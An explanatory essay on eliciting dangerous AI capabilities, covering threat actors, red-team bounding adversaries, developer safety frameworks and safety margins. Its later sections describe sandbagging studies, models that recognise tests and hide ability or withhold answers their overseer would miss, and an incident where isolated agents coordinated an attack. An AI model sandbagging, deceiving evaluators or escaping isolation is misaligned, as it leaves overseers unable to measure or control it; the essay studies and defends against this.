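| The developer's testers | Everything, including a version that doesn't refuse | Large, but shared with other work | High in machine learning, patchy in weapons and hacking | Weeks before release |
| Ordinary user | The product, with its filters | A subscription | Usually low | Spare hours, for as long as the model is on sale |
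| Criminal team | The product, through many accounts | Up to millions of dollars | High in hacking, lower in machine learning | Months |
| State team | The product, and perhaps stolen weights | Almost unlimited | High, with secret data | Years |
| Thief of the weights | The weights, with no filters or monitoring | Enough to run the model | Varies | Unlimited after the theft |
| Insider | Internal tools, perhaps the weights | The employer's computers | High, with knowledge of the model | Until caught |
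| Everyone, once the weights are open | The weights | Small per person, huge in total | The best of anyone who tries | Unlimited |

A criminal or state team that steals a model's weights is the same actor with the same money and skill, but it no longer faces the filters, the monitoring or the risk of losing its account. A developer therefore can't decide which actors to count until it has judged how good its own security is.

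What an actor already knows affects what a test should measure. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses the example of software developers who attack their own employer. The test should measure how much the model improves their ability to carry out a cyberattack, rather than general programming skill or basic knowledge of the company's systems, which these insiders already have.

The actor therefore affects D as well as a. A team of experts needs less from a model than a novice does, so it can cause a catastrophe with a weaker one. But a state that can already build a known weapon gains little from a model that explains how. OpenAI allows for this by tracking only "net new" harms, meaning those the actor could not have caused at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. A developer should calculate D/a separately for each actor and use the lowest result.

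### Bounding adversaries

A developer can't hire the real attackers, so it needs a substitute. Josh Clymer, in his post for Redwood Research on when elicitation bounds risk, calls this a bounding adversary, a team or model at least as dangerous as the attacker it replaces. When the substitute stands in for people who might use or modify the developer's model, he calls the procedure human-bounding elicitation. It sets an upper limit on what those people could get the model to do.

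In his example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to give dangerous help, the developer has good reason to think a lone terrorist can't either.

Clymer describes this as a comparison of labour and skill, which works for a small pool of attackers but is harder to apply to a large crowd. If each of the 100 contractors has a 1% chance of finding a way to draw out a dangerous ability, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. If ordinary users are only a tenth as likely to find one, 1,000 of them match the team, and 10,000 are almost certain to include someone who succeeds. This exaggerates the crowd's advantage because it treats every attempt as independent, when many users will try the same things. Most users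 who find a method won't want to hurt anyone, but if one of them posts it online, a terrorist can use it.

Clymer answers that the red team can read the same posts and papers as the terrorists, so it stays ahead of them even though it is less capable than the whole community of users. This holds only if the developer repeats the test as new methods appear.

Anthropic wants its own red team to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders it pays to report flaws through its bug bounty programmes combined. This goal makes a similar comparison measurable, because both groups attack the same safeguards and Anthropic can count what each one finds. The outsiders are only stand-ins for criminals, though, and a criminal with a good jailbreak has reasons not to report it.

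### Why no team can stand in for the research community

Clymer doubts that a developer could produce a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". The community's size is part of the problem, but time matters more. His bounding argument applies to a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Better scaffolds and post-training methods may appear after the test, too late for the contractors to use them in it.

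For a model on the developer's own servers, Clymer suggests forecasting improvements and monitoring for them. The developer treats a changing deployment as a series of short, fixed periods and reruns its elicitation with the latest methods in each one. If the results become worrying, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

### How much effort is enough

Google DeepMind's safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), sets a looser standard than Clymer's. It says elicitation should find the score a model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. Putting in more quality-adjusted effort than the attacker would be more cautious, but the paper judges this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves the right amount of effort open, because there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance.

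If evaluators only match the attacker's effort, an equally skilled attacker will still get better results about half the time through luck alone. The objection that extra elicitation wastes effort is strongest when the model is nowhere near the danger level, since a little more won't change the decision. When a model is close, a few more months of testing are a small burden compared with being wrong about a catastrophe.

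### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for severe risks, aims for tests that show roughly everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of the AI model. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at the most capable settings and with the best scaffolds available. It also adjusts the tests to the access it expects attackers to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights.

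A rule based on expected access can miss the risk of theft, because no company expects its model to be stolen. A tester could follow the rule for a closed model without trying the fine-tuning a thief would try. OpenAI relies on security controls to prevent theft, so its test results reflect the danger from outsiders only while those controls work.

This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still linked to it in September 2026 when it classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised a month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to develop the framework further, partly in response to a July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

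OpenAI also bases its danger thresholds partly on who is using the model. A model is High for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known threat. It can become Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, keeps these definitions and adds small organisations as the actor in its middle tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit serious flaws without human intervention, so that tier doesn't depend on a human attacker's skill.

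In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk. OpenAI's document is the public summary of the framework it prepared for this purpose.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, describes attackers more concretely. For known chemical and biological weapons, they are individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, the attacker is a "well-resourced team". Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading international universities. A model crosses the new-weapons threshold if such a team could use it to do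 what would otherwise require recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

This definition specifies money and skill, but not how long the team would work, how much computing power it would have or whether it would hold the weights. A tester would have to choose these, and each choice could change the gain considerably.

Anthropic considers a wider set of actors for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that such a model would not make any team of users, including one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, because internal tools are often less restricted than products and an insider might modify a model without permission. Anthropic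 doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

The two companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps an actor. For novices, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's definition for new weapons suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Both baselines stay fixed as public models improve, so a developer can't argue that its model adds little danger merely because its competitors' models are just as dangerous.

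Microsoft's framework appears to be the one that scored 75% for matching its elicitation resources to those of attackers. Google relies on conservative evaluations instead. Its approach is easier to carry out because its testers don't have to imitate every attacker, but it works only if it allows enough for the effort they leave out.

These are all written commitments, and the comparison lists among its limitations that they may not reflect what companies do in practice. To know whose effort a result represents, an outsider also needs the test records.

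### Evidence about novices and experts

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. The trial, which involved 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025, found no significant uplift on the main endpoint. This supports a fairly high danger threshold for novices using models from that time.

The result doesn't rule out a useful amount of help. If 10% of the people without a model would have succeeded, the model would have had to raise that to about 28% for a trial of this size, with two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would probably have missed an improvement from 10% to 15%, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying. Newer models may also help more. The result is also weak evidence of how much a model would help Anthropic's well-resourced team, which would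 already have the laboratory skills that novices lack.

The evidence on skilled outsiders is mixed. METR's small gain on GPT-4 suggests that a competent outside team may add little to a well-trained model. But METR didn't have the weights, so it better represents a capable customer than someone who has stolen them. Google DeepMind's paper reports that new techniques have improved performance surprisingly far even without privileged access.

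States may have an advantage that testers can't copy by working harder. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is not capable enough to cause serious cyber harm, uses fine-tuning as evidence of good elicitation. It warns that a state may have better training data, such as a private database of security vulnerabilities. It proposes a more conservative capability threshold and an independent review of the developer's elicitation. The review can catch careless testing, but the reviewers won't have the state's data.

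A direct comparison would help more than any of these results. Several teams would get the same model and the same dangerous task, with one attribute varied at a time. One team might have a month with the product, another a year with the product, and a third a year with the weights. The differences between their gains would show which attributes a developer most needs to specify, and where cheaper testers are good enough.

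### When the weights are open

Releasing a model's weights gives every actor the same access as a thief who stole them, and removing the safeguards from a more capable model exposes more dangerous ability. In the formula, D falls because the developer's filters and monitoring no longer protect anyone, and a rises because anyone can fine-tune the model.

Releasing the weights also removes half of Clymer's remedy. A developer can keep rerunning its tests as methods improve, but it can't withdraw a model that people have already copied if those tests reveal a danger. The release decision therefore has to be based on the largest gain anyone is likely to achieve while the weights are still in use, which may be for years. A team of 100 contractors can still show what a lone attacker could do on the day of release.

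OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists releasing the weights and enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can make an earlier capability report inapplicable, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A developer that has tested what ordinary users can do with a closed model can't reuse the result when it decides to publish the weights.

### A research model used only inside a company

Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute to train a model for alignment research and never sells it. An unenhanced model needs 100 units to be useful, as in the earlier invented example. The company's research scaffold gives a 5x gain, so models become useful at 20 units.

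Ordinary customers and the open community are not on the list because they have no access. That leaves insiders, anyone who might steal the weights, and the model itself, which needs separate tests. The company's estimates for the people on the list are as follows.

| Actor | Danger level | Gain | Dangerous from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, with monitoring in place | 1,200 | 8x | 150 |
| Criminal team with the weights | 1,000 | 10x | 100 |
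| State team with the weights | 1,000 | 20x | 50 |

The danger threshold is higher for an insider because the company's monitoring would stop some attempts, whereas a thief can run the model unobserved. The 60-unit model is safely below the thresholds for insiders and criminals but above the threshold for a state. It is therefore inside the band only if the company can keep state thieves out, which elicitation tests cannot measure. Against well-resourced attackers, Anthropic recommends security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, adjusted to the strongest plausible attackers.

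If the company does have good enough security against states, the criminal team sets the threshold, and the band runs from 20 to 100 units. Suppose the company builds a better scaffold that doubles its research gain to 10x, so models become useful at 10 units. Insiders can use the scaffold immediately, and if it doubles their gain too, to 16x, their threshold falls to 75 units, below the criminal team's. The band is then 7.5x wide, up from 5x, but it would have been 10x wide if the insiders' gain had stayed the same. When a company keeps its research tools to itself, insiders benefit first from better elicitation, so the company should repeat the insider test whenever it upgrades its scaffold.

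To run that test, the company could give a trusted employee normal credentials, the current scaffold and a month to reach a dangerous result without setting off the monitoring. The task should be one the employee couldn't already do, which for a machine-learning researcher probably means hacking or biology. The most senior staff are harder to imitate because they might be able to switch off the monitoring or alter the model. Testers who work for the chief executive are also badly placed to play a malicious one, so an outside team that reports to the board would be better.

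OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both cover some internal models. OpenAI's framework covers agents used only in-house if they substantially advance the capability frontier, and it requires protection against both internal and external attackers for models at the Critical level. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

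The list of actors can also grow while the model stays inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates a research stage, in which models run in closed environments, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work. OpenAI requires a safety review between the two. That review is the right time for the invented company to look at the insider's row again, because access may grow from a few researchers to hundreds of employees, some with skills that nobody on the original team had.

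## Checking whether the model can do more than testers drew out

A red team can imitate thieves and insiders, but however skilled it is, it cannot show whether the model would do more outside a test than inside it. Something in real use may bring out an ability that the test did not.

### Why a model might beat its test result

Sandbagging is the deliberate version of the problem, in which a model holds back on a test to avoid the consequences of a high score. Researchers created such a motive in *Propensities Please* (2026) by telling a model that its goal was to help as many users as possible, and that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead its developer to modify it. Sandbagging is hard to detect because testers may not know the model's real ability.

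A model can also underperform without intending to. It may remain averse to dangerous tasks even after its developer has trained it to comply with every request. Some training hides an ability without removing it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, give the example of unlearning, which aims to delete dangerous knowledge but sometimes only makes it harder to draw out. They also warn that a model trained not to refuse may stop refusing openly but fail quietly instead.

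Models learn largely from human writing, so they may copy human limits. In a post for Redwood Research, Clymer imagines asking a model to fool a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The model might write what a person would write instead of working out what would affect the probe. A model's best method may also be one that no person would choose. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts, so an agent trained to copy the experts might do worse.

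Finally, a model may find something in deployment that the test didn't offer. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate without being told to, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

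Fine-tuning a single agent would not have revealed that ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) note in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that fine-tuning doesn't help estimate gains from tools or scaffolds. To catch those gains, testers have to run many copies at once in a realistic environment that includes the shared systems nobody intended as tools.

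### Arguing that the model is not sandbagging

The approach that takes the least work is to prompt a helpful-only model and argue that its performance is close to its real ability. In Clymer's version of the argument, the developer first lists the ways a model might underperform. Helpful-only training probably removes the ones that also appear in ordinary tasks. For example, aversion to harm should disappear if the training includes some dangerous requests. Sandbagging on only a few important tests could survive the training, so the developer needs separate evidence that it is unlikely.

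Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't conceive of the strategy, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or its performance falls as expected when tasks get harder. At the time, he thought models could barely reason about deceiving a tester. By December 2025, Taylor and colleagues could cite studies in which frontier models recognised tests, behaved differently during them and imitated weaker systems. Developers can therefore no longer assume that a frontier model is incapable of sandbagging.

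The other two kinds of evidence rely on sandbagging being difficult whether a model does it on a few tasks or many. If it sandbags on only a few, its scores on them will look odd beside the rest, and if it sandbags on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the behavior. Clymer applies this to research, arguing that a model that puts an unusual number of bugs into important safety work will attract suspicion, while one that hides its research ability in general has to withstand "an army of ML engineers" trying to improve it.

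The dilemma is weaker where nobody knows what score to expect. Clymer admits he has no idea how well a model should manipulate its internal activity to fool a probe, so a low score on that task would not look odd. Many of the abilities that matter most for loss of control are similarly unfamiliar.

### The argument from fine-tuning on the dangerous task

If a developer can't rule out sandbagging, it can try to train it away by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task and then testing it on held-out examples. Clymer's argument that this works has three premises:

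1. If the model would sandbag on the test tasks, it also sandbags on the training tasks.
2. The training signal punishes sandbagging, so a model that holds back gets a lower reward or a higher loss, the error that training reduces.
3. Where the signal punishes sandbagging, training removes it, and it stays removed on the test tasks.

If all three hold, the score after fine-tuning should be close to the best the model would do in deployment.

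The first premise can fail because there are too few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model sandbags only on a task that involves colluding with other AIs, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, in which case training never punishes the sandbagging. If it sandbags on two tasks, there is still a 22% chance that both are in the test set.

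Testers may also deliberately train a model on tasks that differ from the test, because training on the test task can teach the skill instead of revealing it. Clymer's example is a model that behaves badly whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn this from examples, so success after training would be little evidence of what the model could do before. But the more the training tasks differ from the test, the easier it is for a model to sandbag only on the test.

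Even when the training and test tasks match, the text can differ. A model may be able to tell its own writing from a demonstration that someone else wrote. It could then copy good demonstrations faithfully during training but hold back when it writes its own answers. Clymer's remedies include mixing human and AI text irregularly within a demonstration, so the model can't predict whose words come next. Testers can also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it produces them.

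The second premise fails when people can't recognise or produce work as good as the model's best. If graders give a mediocre answer and an excellent one the same mark, the model can hold back without lowering its score. People can partly make up for this by spending a week checking or writing something that an agent produces in five minutes. But a model that is weaker than people overall may still be far better at one thing, such as recognising an anonymous author by their style.

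There is a good argument for the third premise. A sandbagging model has to reason that it is being tested and should do badly. Training can reduce the loss by deleting that reasoning, a simple change that should need few examples, as removing refusals does. However, good demonstrations of dangerous work are expensive, so a developer may lack even those few. Sandbagging on one task in a thousand also barely affects the average loss, even if that task determines whether the model is dangerous.

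Some abilities may not come directly from training. A future model with a long-lasting memory might learn from a month of work because its ability to learn over days happened to extend that far. A developer that can't train on month-long tasks can't train the model to show this ability. Clymer also considers whether a model could interfere with its own training, but he is more worried about ordinary failures such as having too few examples.

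Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, needs no demonstrations but depends on the model making good attempts. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to underperform could resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the hidden ability.

The first premise is probably the weakest for dangerous tasks, because that is where a model has the most reason to sandbag selectively on a few tests. For alignment research, the second is probably the weakest, because good work there is so hard to recognise.

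### Testing elicitation on models with a known secret

Researchers can check the argument by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether someone else can get it back. In a password-locked model, training makes the model imitate a weaker one unless its prompt contains a password. The researchers know the unlocked score, so they can calculate the share of the hidden ability that a method recovers:

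share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced these models in 2024, using models of about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Demonstrations from one group of problems also unlocked performance on other groups, and sometimes even abilities locked with a different password. These results support the first and third premises.

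The second premise also failed in these experiments. When a weaker model wrote the demonstrations, the locked model outperformed it but stayed below its own full ability, however many examples it saw. When the task was to critique faulty code, even good reference critiques left the locked model far below its full ability. The team thinks it couldn't imitate them well because it had originally learned to write critiques through reinforcement learning. Examples written by the unlocked model closed the gap, but a developer facing a model that is really sandbagging won't have such examples.

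Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the test adversarial. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging without knowing how they were trained. The blue team first had 160 hours of staff time to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. The percentages show the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

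| Model | What the red team had built | Before fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

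The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The percentages it gave probably overstate its confidence, because under the rules a sandbagger counted as caught only if the team was at least 90% confident.

Prompting misled the blue team because it also improved honest models' performance, sometimes with irrelevant text such as Bible verses. Probes correctly flagged Cedar, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

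Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task fully recovered the hidden ability of both sandbaggers. The blue team missed Oak's hidden ability only because it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, compared with 13 from the password, so the formula gives a recovery of about 270%. The score with the password is therefore not a ceiling, though some of the gain may come from a skill that the demonstration taught. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, which would inflate the figure.

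This method was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on hard science questions from a single demonstration, so a large gain didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

Two other kinds of training did less well. Teaching the models to answer harmful requests cut refusals to nearly zero but recovered none of the hidden ability, and most other scores fell. Earlier studies had more success, often with training examples closer to the test. So a developer that tests a helpful-only model, as OpenAI does, shouldn't assume that removing refusals also removed sandbagging.

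Fine-tuning on tasks other than the hacking puzzles raised Cedar's score on the puzzles but not Oak's. One worked science question raised Cedar's score by 17 points, while training on coding or general reasoning didn't change Oak's. This fits half of Clymer's dilemma, since broad sandbagging was easy to train out. The other half fits poorly because Oak's narrow sandbagging was not distinctive enough to identify. The blue team noticed that Oak kept making mistakes with its tools on the hacking puzzles, but an honest weak model made similar mistakes.

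### Newer methods and their limits

In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King published *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, which describes a way to recover hidden capabilities without changing a model's weights. They compare the model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, and find the direction in which the two differ. Then they set the activity along that direction to its honest value while the model answers new questions. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden multiple-choice performance, about as much as fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction.

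A direction found with harmless school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, so testers might not need dangerous examples at all. This is useful where the first premise is weak, though the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests.

On three locked models that another group had built, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on models with a protection called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity each time it runs. A direction found in models that researchers had told to sandbag didn't work on models they had trained to sandbag, and vice versa. Testers therefore can't expect a direction from a laboratory model to work on a model that sandbags without being told or trained to. They need honest answers from the suspect model, and without a password they can't be sure which of its answers are honest.

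A November method in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) has the same requirement. Attention heads are the components of a language model that carry information between parts of a text. When the researchers gave four models an incentive to answer wrongly, groups of heads that normally worked together became less connected. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered some of the hidden performance and lowered honest scores by at most 1.25 points.

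The researchers tried four ways of grouping the heads in each model. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping, the heads they chose beat the average for heads picked at random. This shows that they had found relevant parts of the model, but beating random heads is a much lower standard than matching fine-tuning, and the size of the gain varied between models.

Methods can also succeed for reasons that won't apply to other models. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, a forum post, researchers instructed a model to fail Olympiad mathematics problems and try its best on everything else. Fine-tuning it on a weaker model's answers to other tasks recovered much of the hidden ability, but only because the training made the model worse at following its instructions, including the instruction to sandbag. That effect wouldn't help with a model that sandbags without being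 instructed to.

Every test model in these studies underperformed because researchers made it do so. Taylor and colleagues think password-locked models may be easier to elicit than real sandbaggers, which could adapt to the attempt. But real sandbaggers might be easier to catch, because they may have to reason about when and how to fail, and a developer could read that reasoning. Clymer adds that a stress test can measure recovery only up to a level that researchers can already observe. Researchers can't build a test model that hides an ability nobody can unlock in the first place.

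Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that a method's success on an easily elicited test model reflects the model's weakness rather than the method's strength. They trained a model to withhold only the answers that its overseer would probably have missed. It resisted prompting and, to some extent, further training, while still working out many of the answers in its private reasoning. Elicitation methods need to succeed on models like this before a developer can put much weight on a recovery figure near 100%.

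### What hidden ability does to each edge

A model that hides dangerous ability is closer to the upper edge than its test results suggest. Suppose a model could score 70% on a cyber suite but scores 20% while sandbagging, and a tenfold increase in training compute is worth 20 points. If elicitation recovers 94% of the hidden ability, testers measure 67%, and the missing 3 points are equivalent to 1.4 times the training compute. If it recovers 44%, as the August method did on one of the models built by another group, they measure 42%. The missing 28 points are then equivalent to 25 times the compute, enough to move a model from the bottom of a 10x band to well above the top.

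At this threshold, testers should fine-tune the model on a few correct demonstrations of each dangerous task, even if nothing suggests that it is sandbagging. They need demonstrations of each task because a model like Oak will reveal its ability only on the task they train. If the demonstrations teach the model a little extra skill, testers will overestimate the danger, which is the safer mistake. They should still investigate large gains, because a developer that trains sandbagging away without noticing it loses a warning about the model's motives.

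A model that withholds effort near the threshold of usefulness looks less useful than it is, so the developer may train a more powerful model than necessary. Finke and colleagues distinguish sandbagging on safety work, such as alignment research, from sandbagging to hide a dangerous skill.

The remedy that worked best in the tests is hard to use for open-ended research, because it may be impossible to write a good example answer and reinforcement learning needs a reliable judge. The remaining option is to train the model on checkable tasks and hope that its effort carries over to open-ended research, but this approach failed on Oak.

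A developer could look for a narrow shortfall by comparing the model's alignment research with its ordinary machine-learning work on tasks of similar length. But alignment work lacks a clear signal of success, so an honest model might show the same shortfall. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped sensible hypotheses after weak experiments and left most of their budgets unspent, as a sandbagging researcher might. Nothing suggests that they were sandbagging, and poor research judgement explains the result at least as well, but a reviewer who saw only the papers couldn't tell which was the cause.

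A better check mixes in research problems that the team has solved but not published, so that the team can grade the answers and write demonstrations. The model must not be able to tell which problems these are, or it could do well on them and hold back on the rest, much as the model built by Finke and colleagues withheld only what its overseer would have missed.

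## Setting a safety margin for later elicitation gains

Even a test that drew out everything a model could do would soon be out of date, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. Developers can allow for this by keeping a safety margin between a model's measured capability and the danger threshold. If the threshold is at 50 units of training compute and the margin is 2x, the developer treats 25 units as the limit, and the band is half as wide.

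### What a margin covers

Developers often keep improving a model after testing it, for example by training it further, connecting it to more tools or letting it reason for longer. The developer decides when to release these changes, so it can test each one first. Of these changes, the margin has to cover only those released without testing.

A developer cannot control how outsiders improve elicitation. Somebody may publish a better scaffold, a cheaper way of fine-tuning or a new jailbreak the week after the test, making the same weights more dangerous.

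The margin also has to cover error in the test. Testers may have made too few attempts, stopped at too small a budget or missed an ability that the model was hiding. In the earlier sandbagging example, even the better recovery method left a 1.4x shortfall. Frequent testing keeps the allowance for later improvements small, but repeating a weak test does not remove its error.

Later gains from the developer and from outsiders can combine. Suppose the developer's further training doubles what a model can do on dangerous tasks, and a new public scaffold gives a 1.5x gain. A customer who uses the scaffold with the updated model may get a 3x gain. A thief who copied the old weights gets only the 1.5x, plus whatever their own fine-tuning adds. The margin has to cover the larger of these two total gains.

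### Counting an adversary's advantage once

An adversary may be better at elicitation than the developer's testers on the day of the test. If a is the adversary's gain, the danger threshold D/a already includes this current advantage, so a developer that also adds it to the margin counts it twice.

In the earlier invented example, an unenhanced model becomes dangerous at 1,000 units, the testers get a 5x gain and the adversary gets 20x. The developer can set the threshold from the adversary's gain, at 1,000/20 = 50 units, and divide by 1.7 to allow for growth in gains before the next test. This gives a limit of about 29 units. The developer can also set the threshold from its testers' gain, at 1,000/5 = 200 units, then divide by 4 for the adversary's lead and by 1.7 for growth, which gives the same limit.

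If the developer starts from 50 units and still includes the 4x, the limit falls to about 7 units. Models in the example become useful at 20 units, so the developer would wrongly conclude that there is no band. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A developer that starts from 200 units and allows only for growth gets a limit of about 115, and would pass a 60-unit model that is already dangerous in the adversary's hands.

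A safety margin can also count test error twice. If the developer calculated the threshold using the upper end of its interval for the adversary's gain, the threshold already allows for noise in that measurement.

### If elicitation adds 3x a year

The size of the margin depends on how fast elicitation improves, which nobody has measured well. In a note to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic estimated that improvements after pretraining were equivalent to about 3x more training compute a year. It multiplied this by 4.2x a year for growth in compute and 2.8x for better algorithms, which gave about 35x a year for 2018 to 2024. Anthropic cited published estimates for the other two figures but called the 3x informal. The 3x is also a general rate, so dangerous tasks may improve faster or slower.

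Assume that it holds for dangerous tasks and covers everyone's later improvements together. If elicitation multiplies performance by g each year, a developer that will test again in t months needs a margin of

margin = g^(t/12)

The table applies this to the 2.5x band from the earlier example, in which models become useful at 20 units and dangerous at 50.

| Time until the next test | Margin | Limit (units) | Width left |
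|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3x | 38 | 1.9x |
| 6 months | 1.7x | 29 | 1.4x |
| 12 months | 3x | 17 | 0.8x (no band) |
| 3 years, with the weights released for good | 27x | 1.9 | 0.1x (no band) |

Growth of 3x a year uses up a factor of 2.5 in about ten months, so a band remains only if tests are closer together than that. Testing every six months leaves a small band, and testing once a year leaves none.

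These margins cover growth alone. If the test could also be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the half-yearly margin rises to 2.6x and the band disappears, while quarterly testing would still leave a band of 1.3x. Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. If the old result stays in force for that month, the half-yearly margin has to be 1.9x, even without test error.

The width of the band also depends heavily on the assumed rate of elicitation gains. If gains were 2x a year, yearly testing would leave a band 1.25x wide. If they were 10x a year, half-yearly testing would leave no band, and quarterly testing would leave one 1.4x wide.

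"No band" here means that no model is both useful on the day of the test and safe until the next one. But the developer's own research elicitation will probably improve over the year. A 16-unit model is just under the limit for yearly testing. If the research gain also triples each year, the model becomes useful after two or three months and stays below the danger threshold until the year is over. A developer that can wait may get some use out of a model even when there appears to be no band, provided its research elicitation keeps pace.

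### Copies that nobody can retest

A short interval between evaluations justifies a small margin only if the developer can act on the next result. It can't do that once the weights are public, so the margin has to cover elicitation gains for as long as anyone might use the weights. The 27x margin is based on that longer period.

The same is true of theft. If a spy copies the weights the day after a half-yearly test, the 1.7x margin runs out in six months, but the thief still has the model. The small margins in the table are therefore adequate only if the developer can keep the weights secure.

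The true figure for a three-year-old model may be lower than 27x. The 3x rate describes progress across successive models, and improvements to one fixed set of weights probably run out sooner. METR's small gain on GPT-4 also suggests this. Defences can also improve, which raises D. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) noted that a model might later need weaker safeguards if defences against biological or cyber attacks advanced. But a developer that relies on either effect for an irreversible release can't undo the release if the effect turns out to be too small. Even a gain of 2.7x over three years, a tenth of the 27x figure, would use up the whole 2.5x band.

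### How Anthropic's margins changed

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. It designed its tests to trigger slightly below the capability level it was worried about. It planned to repeat them after every 4x increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The buffer was larger than the 4x interval so that training could continue while the tests ran.

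That left 1.5x for everything else. If elicitation adds 3x a year, three months of gains would use 1.3x, leaving about 1.1x for test error and any training during the tests. Anthropic acknowledged that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer to allow for the pace of post-training and elicitation.

The company's definition of a dangerous model also allowed for some future elicitation. A model counted as dangerous if it already had the dangerous capability, or could gain it through further post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. Davidson and colleagues later estimated that most fine-tuning costs less than that, so the definition covered much of what someone who stole the model might do to improve it.

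Turning the 6x buffer into a test was harder. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic planned tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would set off the alarm. Anthropic chose half as a conservative threshold to implement the buffer. But nobody can tell whether a 50% pass rate corresponds to a 6x buffer without measuring how the pass rate rises with compute.

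In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, and the latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case.

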